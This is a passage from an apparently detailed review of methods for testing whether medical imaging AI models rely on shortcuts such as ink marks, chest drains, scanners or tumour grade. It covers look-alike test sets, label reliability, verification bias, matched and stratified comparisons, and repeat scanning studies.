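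Researchers can also find deceptive cases by collecting the images that models misclassify. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues, 2026) trained five kinds of neural network on a public collection of dermatoscope images and found 823 images that every network misclassified. Unrelated errors would have produced no more than about three. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, then read 190 of the misclassified images and 80 that every network had classified correctly. Excluding uncertain cases, their majority diagnosis matched the label for 29.6% of the misclassified images and 66.2% of the others.

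The hard images included 22 benign keratoses, the group to which seborrhoeic keratosis belongs. The dermatologists' majority diagnosis was melanoma for 10 of them and correct for only one. They also mistook 18 of 58 melanomas for moles, and 13 of 26 moles for melanomas. Blur explains some of these errors, but the researchers consider the cause unresolved. When networks and experts fail on the same image, the image may lack the evidence needed for a diagnosis, or its label may be wrong. Cino and colleagues could trace the source of 254 labels for hard images, and 245 of these came from microscopic examination. This makes careless labelling unlikely but does not rule out a pathologist's error.

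Newer models do better on difficult collections. In a study reported in The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2026), Anriot and colleagues compared PanDerm, a large model for skin images, with 652 physicians on 1,117 cases chosen to include rare and challenging lesions. Using dermatoscope images alone, PanDerm chose the correct one of nine diagnostic categories in 72.2% of cases, compared with 74.2% for the most experienced dermatologists and 56.7% for an older neural network. Adding ordinary photographs and patient details lowered its accuracy to 66.3%. In separating malignant from benign lesions, the image-only version had an AUC of 0.91 and a specificity of 94%. Its balanced accuracy of 0.82 implies that it missed about 30% of malignant lesions. The ASCO Post does not report how many diagnoses were confirmed by biopsy,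 which makes these results weaker evidence about look-alikes than the MIDAS results.

The highest scores come from models tested on pathology slides. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning Approach to Differentiate Bowen's Disease* tested a model on seborrhoeic keratosis and Bowen's disease, an early skin cancer that can resemble it under the microscope. The AUCs were 0.976 and 0.986, although irritated keratoses remained difficult to classify. A slide shows far more of the disease than a photograph of the skin, but when a pathologist has labelled the same slide by looking at it, a high score may only mean that the model's output matches the pathologist's diagnosis.

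### What a report label measures

The same problem arises on a larger scale when labels come from radiologists' reports. In an invented set of 1,000 mammograms, for example, such labels can reverse the ranking of two models.

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 mammograms show a star-shaped density, which comes from a cancer in 70 women and a radial scar in 30. The radiologist reports all 100 as suspicious and misses cancers in 10 of the other 900 women. Model A flags the 100 mammograms with star shapes and no others. Model B flags all 70 star-shaped cancers and 4 of the 10 cancers the radiologist missed, and it correctly leaves 20 of the 30 scars unflagged.

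| | Sensitivity against reports | Specificity against reports | Sensitivity against true diagnosis | Specificity against true diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 100% | 100% | 87.5% | 96.7% |
| **Model B** | 80% | 99.6% | 92.5% | 98.9% |

Model B is better at detecting cancer and at recognizing benign tissue, but it scores worse on both when the labels come from radiology reports. This is entirely because those labels count the model as wrong when it is right and the radiologist is wrong. Look-alike tests are meant to examine these same cases.

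Labels of this kind are common. *Towards Generalist Biomedical AI* (2023) includes mammograms labelled with BI-RADS, the standard scale radiologists use to grade how suspicious a breast looks. Dolphin and Knowles (2026), in *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, scored three models against a panel of three dermatologists who graded the same photographs. The models agreed with the dermatologists about as well as the dermatologists agreed with one another, or slightly less well, depending on the measure. This comparison is useful if the aim is to reproduce a dermatologist's reading, but it doesn't measure how often both are wrong.

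Labels based on a dermatologist's impression may often be wrong for suspicious moles. In Haggenmüller and colleagues' data, an expert panel of pathologists disagreed with the dermatologist's initial impression in 264 of the 792 cases. In 168 of those, the dermatologist had suspected a melanoma that the panel ruled out. *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set* (2022), the later paper on Diverse Dermatology Images, found that dermatologists did worse on dark skin and uncommon diseases. Labels based on their impressions would therefore hide some of the models' failures on these patients.

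### The lesions nobody biopsies

Testing only biopsied lesions provides better labels but leaves out patients whose doctors saw no reason for a biopsy. This distorts the results when the appearance under study also determines who gets a biopsy, a problem called verification bias.

Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 lesions. Doctors biopsy all 200 that look suspicious, and 40 of the 800 that look bland:

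| | Biopsy finds cancer | Biopsy finds no cancer | No biopsy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Looks suspicious** | 50 | 150 | 0 |
| **Looks bland** | 2 | 38 | 760 |

Among the biopsied lesions, 50 of the 52 cancers looked suspicious, so a suspicious appearance seems to have a sensitivity of 96%. But if the 5% cancer rate in the 40 biopsied bland lesions applied to all 800 bland lesions, there would be 40 bland cancers instead of 2, and the sensitivity would be 50/90, or 56%. Under the same assumption, specificity would rise from 20% among the biopsied lesions, where 38 of the 188 benign lesions looked bland, to an estimated 84% (760/910) for the whole clinic.

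The correction counts each biopsied bland lesion 20 times, because it stands for 20 bland lesions in the clinic. This works only if doctors chose the 40 lesions to biopsy roughly at random. They probably did not, since they may have biopsied a bland spot because the patient said it was growing. If the cancer rate among the 760 lesions without a biopsy were 1%, the sensitivity would be about 84%. Even with random selection, 40 lesions with 2 cancers is a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for the cancer rate runs from about 0.6% to 17%, which corresponds to a sensitivity from 91% down to 27%.

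A model that had learned only to recognise lesions that worry doctors would have high sensitivity for cancer in the biopsied set, but it would also flag most of the benign lesions. The hypothetical 96% sensitivity and 20% specificity are similar to ADAE's 96.9% and 13.1% on MIDAS, but ADAE did more than predict biopsies. Every lesion in that analysis had been biopsied, so a model that predicted only whether a doctor would order a biopsy should have had an AUC near 0.5, and ADAE's was 0.82. Its low specificity is therefore due in large part to a cut-off suited to a different mix of lesions.

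Chiou and colleagues left 244 photographed lesions out of the main analysis because nobody had biopsied them. Including them as benign would have meant relying on doctors' visual judgment again. Evaluators can instead biopsy a random sample of bland lesions, which scars people for little personal benefit, or follow the patients to see whether cancer appears. The Swedish mammography trial used follow-up, counting cancers diagnosed between screenings. A look-alike set needs both benign lesions that look suspicious and cancers that look bland, but without one of these checks it will contain plenty of the former and few of the latter.

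### How firm is the biopsy?

Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues (2017), in *Pathologists’ diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations*, recruited 187 US pathologists to read biopsies of moles and melanomas. Each pathologist read 48 of the 240 cases, and 118 of them reread cases on glass slides at least eight months later without knowing that they had seen them before. The researchers sorted the diagnoses into five classes and compared them with the consensus of three experienced specialists:

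| Class and typical diagnosis | Agreement with the consensus | Same pathologist, same class on rereading |
|---|---|---|
| **I:** ordinary or mildly abnormal mole | 92% | 77% |
| **II:** moderately abnormal mole | 25% | 35% |
| **III:** severely abnormal mole or melanoma in situ | 40% | 60% |
| **IV:** thin invasive melanoma | 43% | 63% |
| **V:** thicker invasive melanoma | 72% | 83% |

The study deliberately included many difficult cases. Elmore and colleagues estimated that in ordinary practice, where about 83% of these biopsies fall into class I, a specialist panel would confirm 82.8% of diagnoses. A look-alike set is more like the study than like ordinary practice, because evaluators also choose cases near the boundary. If 15 of 100 labels in a two-way test are wrong, a perfect model scores 85%, and a model that reproduces the labelling pathologist's mistakes can score higher.

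Even very experienced pathologists often disagree. Haggenmüller and colleagues asked eight expert pathologists, with a median of 34 years of experience, to sort their 792 lesions into invasive melanoma, in situ melanoma, mole or something else. All eight agreed on 53.5% of the lesions, but on only 10 of the 73 in situ melanomas. They were unanimous on 74 of the 96 invasive melanomas thicker than 1 mm, but on only 23 of the 103 thinner ones.

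Adamson and Welch (2019), in *Machine Learning and the Cancer-Diagnosis Problem*, argue that there is a more basic problem than inconsistent reading. Doctors care about cancer as a process, a tumour that will go on to cause symptoms or death, but a slide shows tissue at one moment. In a passage quoted by Healthcare IT News, they therefore say there is "no single right answer" to what constitutes cancer. A model trained on pathologists' labels learns which patterns pathologists call cancer, and it may find many more abnormalities that fit those patterns but would never have harmed anyone.

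Pathologists have changed which lesions they call melanoma. *Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era* describes a study in which pathologists reread 20-year-old cases without knowing the original diagnosis. They diagnosed melanoma in about a third of the lesions that their predecessors had called abnormal moles. A model trained on the old labels would have failed a test with the new ones, even though the tissue had not changed.

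One reply is that the disagreement is concentrated in the middle of the range, so a test that pairs thick melanomas with seborrhoeic keratoses has much firmer labels than one that pairs thin melanomas with abnormal moles. This is a sound reason to trust some look-alike sets more than others, although doctors most need help with early melanomas.

Better procedures can also make the labels more consistent. The hospital that disagreed least with Haggenmüller and colleagues' panel did so in 5.7% of cases, compared with 17.5% to 19.3% at the other larger sites. It routinely used special stains for difficult lesions and required a second reader for melanoma, but it may also have had easier cases. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Classification of Spitz Tumors* (2025) used stains and genetic tests to confirm the type of 379 conventional melanomas and 393 Spitz tumours, which can resemble them. The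 researchers excluded lesions whose type they could not confirm. This made the labels more certain but may have removed some of the tumours that were hardest to tell apart.

None of these measures addresses Adamson and Welch's main point, because a panel or a genetic test can settle what to call a tumour without showing how it would have behaved. Following the patient does not help much either. The surgeon has usually removed the lesion, so no one can see whether it would have spread. According to Cancerworld, Adamson and Welch suggest moving beyond a simple division into "cancer" and "not cancer". An evaluator could apply this to Haggenmüller and colleagues' lesions by scoring a model as right or wrong only on the 424 with a unanimous diagnosis. For the other 368, the evaluator could compare the model's probability of melanoma with the share of pathologists who diagnosed it, to test whether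 the model's uncertainty matches the pathologists' disagreement.

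## Matched and stratified comparisons of real patients

A set of biopsied look-alikes keeps the signs of a disease roughly constant. An evaluator who suspects that a model relies on a drain, a scanner or another disease can keep that cue constant instead by regrouping patients already in a hospital's records. This requires no new or edited images, but it works only for recorded cues and can mislead when the disease itself causes the cue.

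### Holding a cue fixed

In stratification, the evaluator sorts the test cases by a shared cue into groups, called strata, and scores the model separately in each. In matching, the evaluator pairs each diseased patient with a disease-free patient who has the same cues, and scores the model on the whole matched set.

Take an invented model that reads slides of tumour tissue and predicts a molecular marker, meaning a feature of the tumour's genes or proteins that helps doctors choose a treatment. The marker plays the part of the disease. The cue is the tumour's grade, a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the tissue looks. Of 400 high-grade tumours, 60% carry the marker, and of 600 low-grade tumours, 10% do:

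| | With the marker | Without the marker |
|---|---|---|
| **High grade** | 240 | 160 |
| **Low grade** | 60 | 540 |

Suppose the model detects only grade, so every high-grade tumour gets one score and every low-grade tumour a lower one. There are 300 × 700 = 210,000 pairs of a tumour with the marker and one without. The model ranks 240 × 540 = 129,600 of these pairs correctly and 60 × 160 = 9,600 incorrectly. The other 70,800 are ties, which count as half, so the AUC is (129,600 + 35,400)/210,000, or 0.79. Within either grade, every pair is a tie, so the AUC is 0.5.

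Matching gives the same result but excludes some patients. The 240 high-grade tumours with the marker have only 160 possible partners, so matching excludes 80 of them, along with 480 low-grade tumours without the marker. In the remaining 440, high grade is equally common with and without the marker, and the model again scores 0.5. Stratification keeps all 1,000 tumours and shows where a model fails, but each score is based on fewer cases.

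### Hips, chests and voices

The result of matching depends heavily on which cues the evaluator matches on. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, trained a neural network on 17,587 hip X-rays from a New York hospital system, about 3% of which showed a fracture. The network detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. Networks built the same way also predicted 19 other facts from the image, including whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority (AUC 0.79) and which model of scanner had taken it (1.00). The perfect score was for recognising the scanner, although Cajas and colleagues cite the study as showing that the scanner predicted fractures perfectly.

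Badgeley and colleagues then took the 207 fracture images in their test set and chose a similar number of fracture-free images as controls, in four different ways:

| How they chose the controls | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched also on body mass index, pain and a recent fall | 0.67 |
| Matched also on hospital variables, such as scanner, department and order priority | 0.52 |

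The 95% confidence interval for the last figure is 0.46 to 0.58, so the network may have done no better than chance. An evaluator who had recorded only age and sex would have judged the network sound. Order priority reflects a doctor's suspicion, much as an order for antibiotics might in a sepsis alert.

The result applies to this network, not to hip X-rays in general. The researchers had shrunk every image to 299 × 299 pixels, which may have erased fine fracture lines, and had only 572 fracture images for training. They also retested a network that Gale and colleagues had built in Adelaide. It scored 0.99 both before and after matching, although there were fewer variables to match on. The Adelaide network first cropped the image to the hip joint, which removes many cues at the edges, and kept the joint at 1024 × 1024 pixels.

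A network that infers age and falls from an image may still be useful if it is used alone. But when a radiologist combines its score with the patient's history, the same facts count twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this and got an AUC of 0.84 when they treated the network's score and the patient's details as independent evidence, and 0.86 with a model that learned how the two overlap.

In *Impact of Confounding Thoracic Tubes and Pleural Dehiscence Extent*, Rueckel, Trappmann and colleagues (2020) collected 6,434 X-rays of patients lying on their backs, 1,652 of them with a pneumothorax, and stratified them by pneumothorax size and whether a chest drain was visible. CheXNet, a well-known network trained on public NIH images, had an AUC of 0.765 for pneumothorax on one side of the chest. This rose to 0.875 when they compared large pneumothoraces with drains against disease-free images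 without drains. When only the disease-free images had drains, the two networks they tested could not separate the groups at all.

The reversed comparison is a severe test because it compares the two cells of the four-cell grid that hold few patients. The drain raises the scores in one group and the signs of air raise them in the other, so a model that gives the drain and the signs equal weight will also have an AUC near 0.5. Such an AUC therefore does not show that a model makes no use of the air.

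*Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* (Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up by the same group, tested whether better training data would help. In the evaluation set, 75% of one-sided pneumothoraces had a drain, compared with 13% of the disease-free images. One network was trained on 112,120 images, with the edge of the lung outlined in about half of the pneumothoraces. Its AUC was 0.767 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.601 for those without. Another was trained on 75,067 images, with the edge outlined in every pneumothorax, and its AUC was 0.892 with a drain and 0.831 without. Pneumothorax size is unlikely to explain the gap between drained and undrained cases, because between 22% and 28% lacked a drain in each of the three size groups. The second network's improvement may not come from the outlines alone, because its training data also included images from more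 hospitals, among them the one that supplied the test images.

Matching had a similar effect on recorded voices. By July 2022, 44 published papers had reported scores above 0.90 for detecting COVID-19 from coughs, breathing or speech. Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022) collected recordings from 67,842 people in England, 23,514 of whom had tested positive, for *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*. Their best model had an AUC of 0.846 from a single spoken sentence when the data were split randomly.

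Most people in the national testing programme had taken a test because they had symptoms, while many of the uninfected participants came from a random survey of the population. The correlation between symptoms and infection was therefore 0.66 among people enrolled through symptoms, compared with about 0.15 in a simulated general population. The researchers built a test set of 907 infected and 907 uninfected people, matched exactly on recruitment route, ten-year age band, gender and six yes-or-no health questions, including whether they had a cough. On this set the AUC fell to 0.619, and it was about equally low in every matched group.

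### Molecular markers on tissue slides

The largest recent study of this kind is in pathology. Laboratories stain thin slices of a tumour so that pathologists can see the shapes of its cells. Finding a mutation usually takes a separate test, so developers have trained models to predict its result from the stained slide. *Artificial Intelligence for Molecular Biomarker Identification in Gastrointestinal and Hepatobiliary Cancers*, a review of work published up to March 2026, includes 110 studies of such models for cancers of the digestive system and liver alone.

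Dawood, Branson and colleagues (2026), in *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, examined what these models learn, using data from 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer (cancer of the womb's lining). They first identified markers that occur together, or exclude each other, more often than expected by chance. Then they trained models to predict one marker and scored them within groups of patients who shared a linked marker or cancer grade, or had a similar number of mutations. They used permutation tests, which repeat a comparison on randomly reshuffled data, to estimate how large a difference chance alone would produce.

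In colorectal cancer, tumours with high microsatellite instability (MSI), a build-up of errors in repetitive stretches of DNA, often also have a mutation in the gene BRAF. Models for either marker did substantially worse once the researchers grouped patients by the other. This matters for treatment because high MSI predicts a good response to certain immunotherapies, whereas the BRAF mutation is a reason to use drugs that block the mutated protein's pathway. A model that confuses the two markers could score well overall and still point to the wrong drug.

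The team gave figures for grade in its replies to reviewers, which Nature Biomedical Engineering published as the *Peer Review File*. TP53 is a gene that normally stops damaged cells from dividing, and the oestrogen receptor is a protein that makes many breast tumours respond to hormones. The training collection is The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public US archive, and the second collection comes from another US programme.

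| Marker and tumours | AUC, all grades | AUC within a grade |
|---|---|---|
| TP53, breast, training collection | 0.84 | about 0.73 |
| Oestrogen receptor, breast, White patients only | 0.85 | 0.66 (grade 1) |
| TP53, endometrial, training collection | 0.83 | 0.77 (high grade) |
| TP53, endometrial, second collection | 0.61 | 0.53 (high grade) |

These scores show that the models relied partly on grade. A model that used only grade would score 0.5 within a single grade, but in the training collection the models scored between 0.66 and 0.77, so they also used something else in the slides. That could be an effect of the marker or another cue. On high-grade tumours in the second collection, the TP53 model did little better than chance.

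An earlier TP53 model scored 0.70 on high-grade endometrial tumours in the training collection and 0.36 on those in the second. The team attributes this to TP53 mutations being less common among high-grade tumours in the second collection. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because a model that reads only grade would score 0.5 among tumours of one grade, however common the mutation was. Either the model also uses another feature that is associated with the mutation in the training collection and with its absence in the second, or the second collection has so few high-grade tumours that the low score arose by chance.

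Dawood and colleagues also tested how well grade predicts a marker without an image model. According to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, a press statement about the study, the models reached just over 80% on some tasks and grade alone reached about 75%. The statement calls these "accuracy scores" without naming the measure. Since a pathologist grades the tumour anyway, in practice the models add about five percentage points on those tasks.

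### What the reviewers objected to

One of the paper's three reviewers asked whether the problem was specific to the models tested, since other researchers had reported robust results from models that use several variables at once. Dawood's team responded by building new predictors on TITAN, a large model pretrained on 330,000 slides. Some predicted one marker at a time and others predicted all the markers together, and both kinds did worse within strata. For TP53 in endometrial cancer, the joint predictor's score fell from 0.86 to 0.77 on high-grade tumours in the training collection and from 0.74 to 0.60 in the second collection. This is a fairly strong reply, because the pattern held across several different designs.

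The same reviewer doubted that oncologists would accept a 90% accurate prediction of oestrogen-receptor status when a standard stain measures it directly. The team agreed that the models should not replace such tests. They suggested using the models to decide which patients to test first, or to study archived slides when no tissue is left for testing.

Another reviewer suspected that differences between patient populations could explain the results. The team found that patients with and without each breast cancer marker were similar in age and sex. When they repeated the analysis on 717 White patients, the oestrogen-receptor score still fell from 0.85 to 0.66, so ethnicity is unlikely to explain the breast cancer results.

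This reviewer also asked whether the models had too few training examples in each subcategory, and the reply to this question is less convincing. For the breast cancer figures, the team trained a separate model for each grade, using fewer tumours than for the pooled model, so part of the fall from 0.84 to 0.73 may come from having less data. The endometrial figures avoid this problem because they compare one model's score on all tumours with its score on the high-grade ones.

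The remaining reviewer called the paper excellent but found the statistical procedure hard to follow and questioned the use of the AUC. The team added a diagram and explained that it used the AUC only to compare subgroups, not to judge whether a model was ready for the clinic. The editor accepted the revised paper after hearing back from only this reviewer, so it is unclear whether the replies satisfied the other two.

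### When the disease causes the cue

The chief objection to all these studies is that matching can remove real evidence. Suppose a mutation makes cells divide faster and grow more abnormal, which raises the tumour's grade. A model that responds to high grade is then responding to an effect of the mutation, and comparing only tumours of the same grade hides that effect. Epidemiologists call this mistake over-adjustment.

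The grade reader's score on the 1,000 invented tumours falls from 0.79 to 0.5 whether the marker causes high grade or a third factor causes both, because the counts are the same either way. The scores therefore cannot show which explanation is right. Dawood's team described the differences in grade between breast tumours with and without the markers as consistent with genuine biological differences.

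If TP53 mutations reliably raised the grade of endometrial tumours, the link between the mutations and grade should be similar in both collections, but the team reports that it differs. This suggests that the link depends partly on which patients entered each collection, although other causes of high grade may be more common in the second.

Coppock and colleagues deliberately matched on symptoms that COVID-19 causes, such as a new cough. A questionnaire is a simpler way to find out about a cough, so they wanted to know whether a recording contains signs of infection that people cannot notice for themselves. Their 0.619 therefore measures what sound adds to known symptoms, not how well sound detects COVID-19.

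Another test set resembled the general population, with symptoms in 65% of infected people and 20% of uninfected people. On this set, the audio model had an AUC of 0.733, a model that used only answers about symptoms and personal details had 0.757, and the two combined had 0.787. Audio carries usable information about infection, but people can report most of it themselves.

A chest drain is also an effect of the disease, but few would call it over-adjustment to compare patients with the same drain status, because a model that depends on the drain misses untreated patients. The evaluator therefore has to consider both whether the disease causes a cue and whether the model may use it, which depends on the model's purpose. The evaluator should hold grade fixed, whatever causes it, when testing whether a slide model adds anything to a pathologist's report, but not when testing whether the model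 has learned any real effect of a mutation. Dawood and colleagues' results are strong evidence that several models add little information beyond grade, and weaker evidence that the models' use of grade is a shortcut.

### Small groups and unrecorded cues

Each extra cue divides the patients into smaller groups. Six yes-or-no questions allow up to 64 combinations of answers, before any division by age or gender. In the follow-up study of drains, only 9 of the 83 patients with a pneumothorax on both sides had no drain, too few for Rueckel and colleagues to score separately. Some researchers now fill such gaps with synthetic images of drains.

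Scores from small groups vary widely by chance. In a collection a tenth the size of the invented one, the low-grade stratum would contain 6 tumours with the marker and 54 without. A model that guessed at random would have an AUC between about 0.25 and 0.75 in 95% of samples that size. Badgeley and colleagues kept their groups large by taking the most similar control available instead of requiring an exact match, but this can leave small differences between the groups.

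Unmeasured cues are harder to control for. Coppock and colleagues suspected that some of the remaining score of 0.619 came from background noise or unreported symptoms. To check, they replaced each infected person's recording in the matched test set with the most similar recording from an uninfected person. A simpler model, which had scored 0.60 on the original recordings, still scored 0.55. Since none of the substitutes came from infected people, the model was probably responding to something other than infection, though the researchers do not consider this conclusive.

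On tissue slides, the candidates include staining, scanner optics, image compression and slice thickness. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer* lists all four as reasons why models transfer poorly between hospitals.

A single diagnosis can also cover several conditions that look different. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this problem hidden stratification, and found that performance differed by up to 20% between clinically important subgroups. They describe three ways to find such subgroups: experts can relabel the test images in finer categories, a reader can look for patterns in the model's errors, or an algorithm can group similar images automatically. Automatic grouping has a weakness, according to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026). It usually works on a network's internal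 representation, the list of numbers into which the network converts each image, and training encourages networks to discard details of how the image was taken.

### Screening for usable cues

Newer tools help evaluators decide which cues to match on. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) introduced G-AUDIT, a tool developed by researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration to check a dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. It scores every recorded attribute on utility, which is how much knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the diagnosis, and detectability, which is how well a small network can recover the attribute from the image. When the disease causes the image, G-AUDIT trains that network separately for each diagnosis, so the network cannot infer the attribute from the disease. An attribute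 is a likely shortcut only if it scores high on both measures.

The researchers applied it to a public collection of 25,331 skin images, labelled malignant or benign:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Original image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Image height was easy to recover even though the researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions. Height is probably a proxy for the camera or clinic. To estimate how far performance could fall, they added an artificial mark to the images, made it as informative as these attributes during training, and then reversed its link with the diagnosis in the test. The AUC fell by about 0.2, which is a worst case because a real model may not use the attribute at all. Drenkow and colleagues add that a genuine sign of disease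 would also score high on both measures, so someone with medical knowledge has to review the list.

G-AUDIT needs a record of each attribute. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) introduces CAPRA, a method for finding relevant subgroups when those records are missing or incomplete.

ShortKit-ML, the toolkit from Cajas and colleagues, searches a trained network's internal representation for traces of attributes such as sex or age that the diagnosis does not explain. Three of its detectors flagged a shortcut in every simulated dataset that contained none, so the researchers advise users to leave those three out. On chest X-rays from CheXpert, three to five of the other ten detected the patient's sex, depending on the network. But a network can encode sex without using it for diagnosis, so a matched or stratified test is still needed to tell whether the diagnosis depends on it.

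## Repeat imaging and simulated patients

Matching can only hold fixed the cues that somebody recorded. Taking a second picture of the same mole avoids this problem, because the patient's age, skin and disease are the same in both pictures even if nobody recorded them. If a model's answer changes, the difference in photography must have caused it. Researchers use simulated patients to change the disease while keeping the rest of the patient the same. They build a digital body with or without a tumour and pass simulated X-rays through it.

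### The same moles with and without ink

Doctors often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before removing it, so a diagnostic model can learn to associate the ink with melanoma. Winkler and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested a neural network trained on more than 120,000 dermatoscope images and already on the European market as a medical device. They imaged 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas with and without ink, then cropped the marked images around the lesion to remove the ink.

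| Images | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC | Benign moles called melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unmarked** | 95.7% | 84.1% | 0.969 | 17 of 107 |
| **Marked** | 100% | 45.8% | 0.922 | 58 of 107 |
| **Cropped** | 100% | 97.2% | 0.993 | 3 of 107 |

The ink turned at least 41 correct answers into false alarms. It also raised the number of melanomas detected from 22 to all 23, but the lesion had not changed, so the extra detection doesn't show that the network recognized melanoma any better. Winkler and colleagues suspect that marks were more common on melanomas than on moles in the training images.

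The AUC fell much less than the specificity. Every lesion in the second set was inked, so the ink raised the scores of moles and melanomas alike and largely preserved their ranking. But it also pushed many moles over the fixed cut-off. An evaluator who compared only the two AUCs would have missed most of the ink's effect. In a clinic, where only some lesions are marked, the ink would disturb the ranking as well.

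Cropping gave better results than the unmarked images, which had no ink to remove, so it must have affected the results in some other way, perhaps by cutting away surrounding skin or making the lesion fill more of the frame. Comparing marked with unmarked images is therefore a cleaner test of the ink's effect. The two photographs of each lesion still differ slightly in angle and lighting, and a second unmarked photograph would show how many answers change for those reasons alone. Such differences are unlikely to explain 41 extra errors in the same direction.

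Winkler's group later superimposed scale bars, the small printed rulers in many dermatoscope images. According to Physician's Weekly, four of the bars cut specificity to between 0% and 43.9% without significantly changing sensitivity. At 0%, the network called every benign lesion a melanoma. One bar also lowered the AUC to 0.520, which means the network ranked melanomas above benign lesions only slightly more often than chance.

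### One slide, several scanners

Tissue slides suit this design well because a laboratory can scan the same slide on any number of machines. The scans still need aligning, or a model might give different answers simply because each scan shows a slightly different area. For *SCORPION* (2025), a public test set, researchers scanned 48 slides on five machines and aligned the scans with software. They then cropped ten matching squares, each 0.8 mm wide, from the scans of each slide, which gave 480 tissue areas with five images of each.

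*Deep Learning Predicts EGFR Mutation Status from Histology Images* gives the most direct count of how often rescanning a specimen changes a model's answer. Mutations in the gene EGFR make some lung cancers respond to targeted drugs, and the model predicts from an ordinary stained slide whether a tumour has one. The researchers scanned 323 specimens on six machines, using two magnifications on one of them. They applied the same cut-off to every scan, chosen to give 90% sensitivity on separate data. Predictions from five of the six scanners agreed in 90.4% of cases, and predictions from the two magnifications agreed in 92.9%. The answer therefore depended on the scanner for at least 31 specimens and on the magnification for about 23. Scores from each pair of scanners were closely correlated (0.867 to 0.951), but a small shift can change the answer when a score lies near the cut-off.

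In *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025) compared five foundation models (large pretrained networks that developers adapt to particular tasks) on what appears to be the same collection. They built an EGFR predictor on each model and tested it on 224 specimens. For each specimen, they divided the standard deviation of the raw scores across scanners by the absolute value of their mean. Averaged over specimens, this ratio ranged from 0.32 to 0.45 across the five models.

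It is hard to tell from that ratio how many diagnoses would change. Raw scores of −0.8 and −1.2 give a ratio of 0.2, while −3.8 and −4.2 give 0.05, although the scanner moved the score by the same amount. A model can therefore get a better ratio by being more confident. However, the ratio did detect a scanner effect that a plot did not show. When Carloni and colleagues plotted the slides using the internal representation of one model, UNI, the points did not seem to cluster by scanner, yet UNI's ratio was 0.40.

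The team then added a training penalty that made representations of the same specimen from different scanners more similar, and those of different specimens from the same scanner less similar. The ratio fell by 8% to 69% across the five models and the AUC rose slightly for each, so at least for this task, the models could depend less on the scanner without losing accuracy.

Prostate grading was more consistent. In *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025), researchers scanned the same slides on three scanners and ran three models on the results. Average agreement on the cancer's grade was between 0.905 and 0.956, on a scale where 1 is perfect and large disagreements count for more than small ones. Most slides received the same grade on every scanner, and most of the rest moved by one step. Because single-step changes lower the score only slightly,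 these averages give little indication of how many patients would get a different grade. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, a protocol for another prostate study, includes a plan to also report the percentage of slides with conflicting predictions for each pair of scanners.

Many studies report only whether the AUC stayed stable. In *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model*, a lung cancer model had AUCs of 0.870, 0.877 and 0.884 on slides from three scanners. It ranked slides about equally well on each, but a model can have the same AUC on two scanners and still give many slides different answers. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites a study of identical slides in which the AUC stayed largely stable while calibration,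 the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, shifted with the scanner. Results for the inked moles followed much the same pattern.

An average over several scanners can also hide one that behaves differently. *UWarp* (2025) introduces software that aligns scans closely enough to compare a model's predictions at the same spot in the tissue. The researchers used it to test a model that predicts whether chemotherapy will clear the cancer, on 50 breast samples that were each scanned five times. The model's predictions on scans from the 3DHistech machine correlated least with its predictions on scans from the other machines.

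The scanner used for the training slides can also affect a classifier's accuracy. In *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, researchers scanned 112 cases, covering 14 kinds of sarcoma and its look-alikes, on three machines. They trained a separate classifier on the images from each machine and tested them all on slides from an Aperio scanner. Classifiers built on four of the pretrained networks were noticeably less accurate when their training images came from another make of scanner, while those built on TITAN and UNI-v2 maintained their accuracy.

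### Changing the stain

Staining is harder to repeat than scanning because it alters the slide. In *Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images*, researchers restained 39 sections whose original stain was weak. In 38 of them, their model's tumour outlines matched the reference about equally well before and after restaining. In the other, the model had found no tumour in the weakly stained original. This is a good result, but outlining a visible tumour is a different task from inferring a mutation, and the test covered only the change from a weak stain to a stronger one.

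Another approach is to stain neighbouring slices of tissue differently. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes PLISM, a dataset that combines 13 staining conditions with seven scanners to give 91 versions of tissue from 46 organs. Neighbouring slices contain slightly different cells, so PLISM keeps the disease a little less constant than rescanning the same slice does. The paper also reports that changing the scanner appeared to shift a network's internal representation by roughly the same amount for every image, which suggests a fairly simple correction might work.

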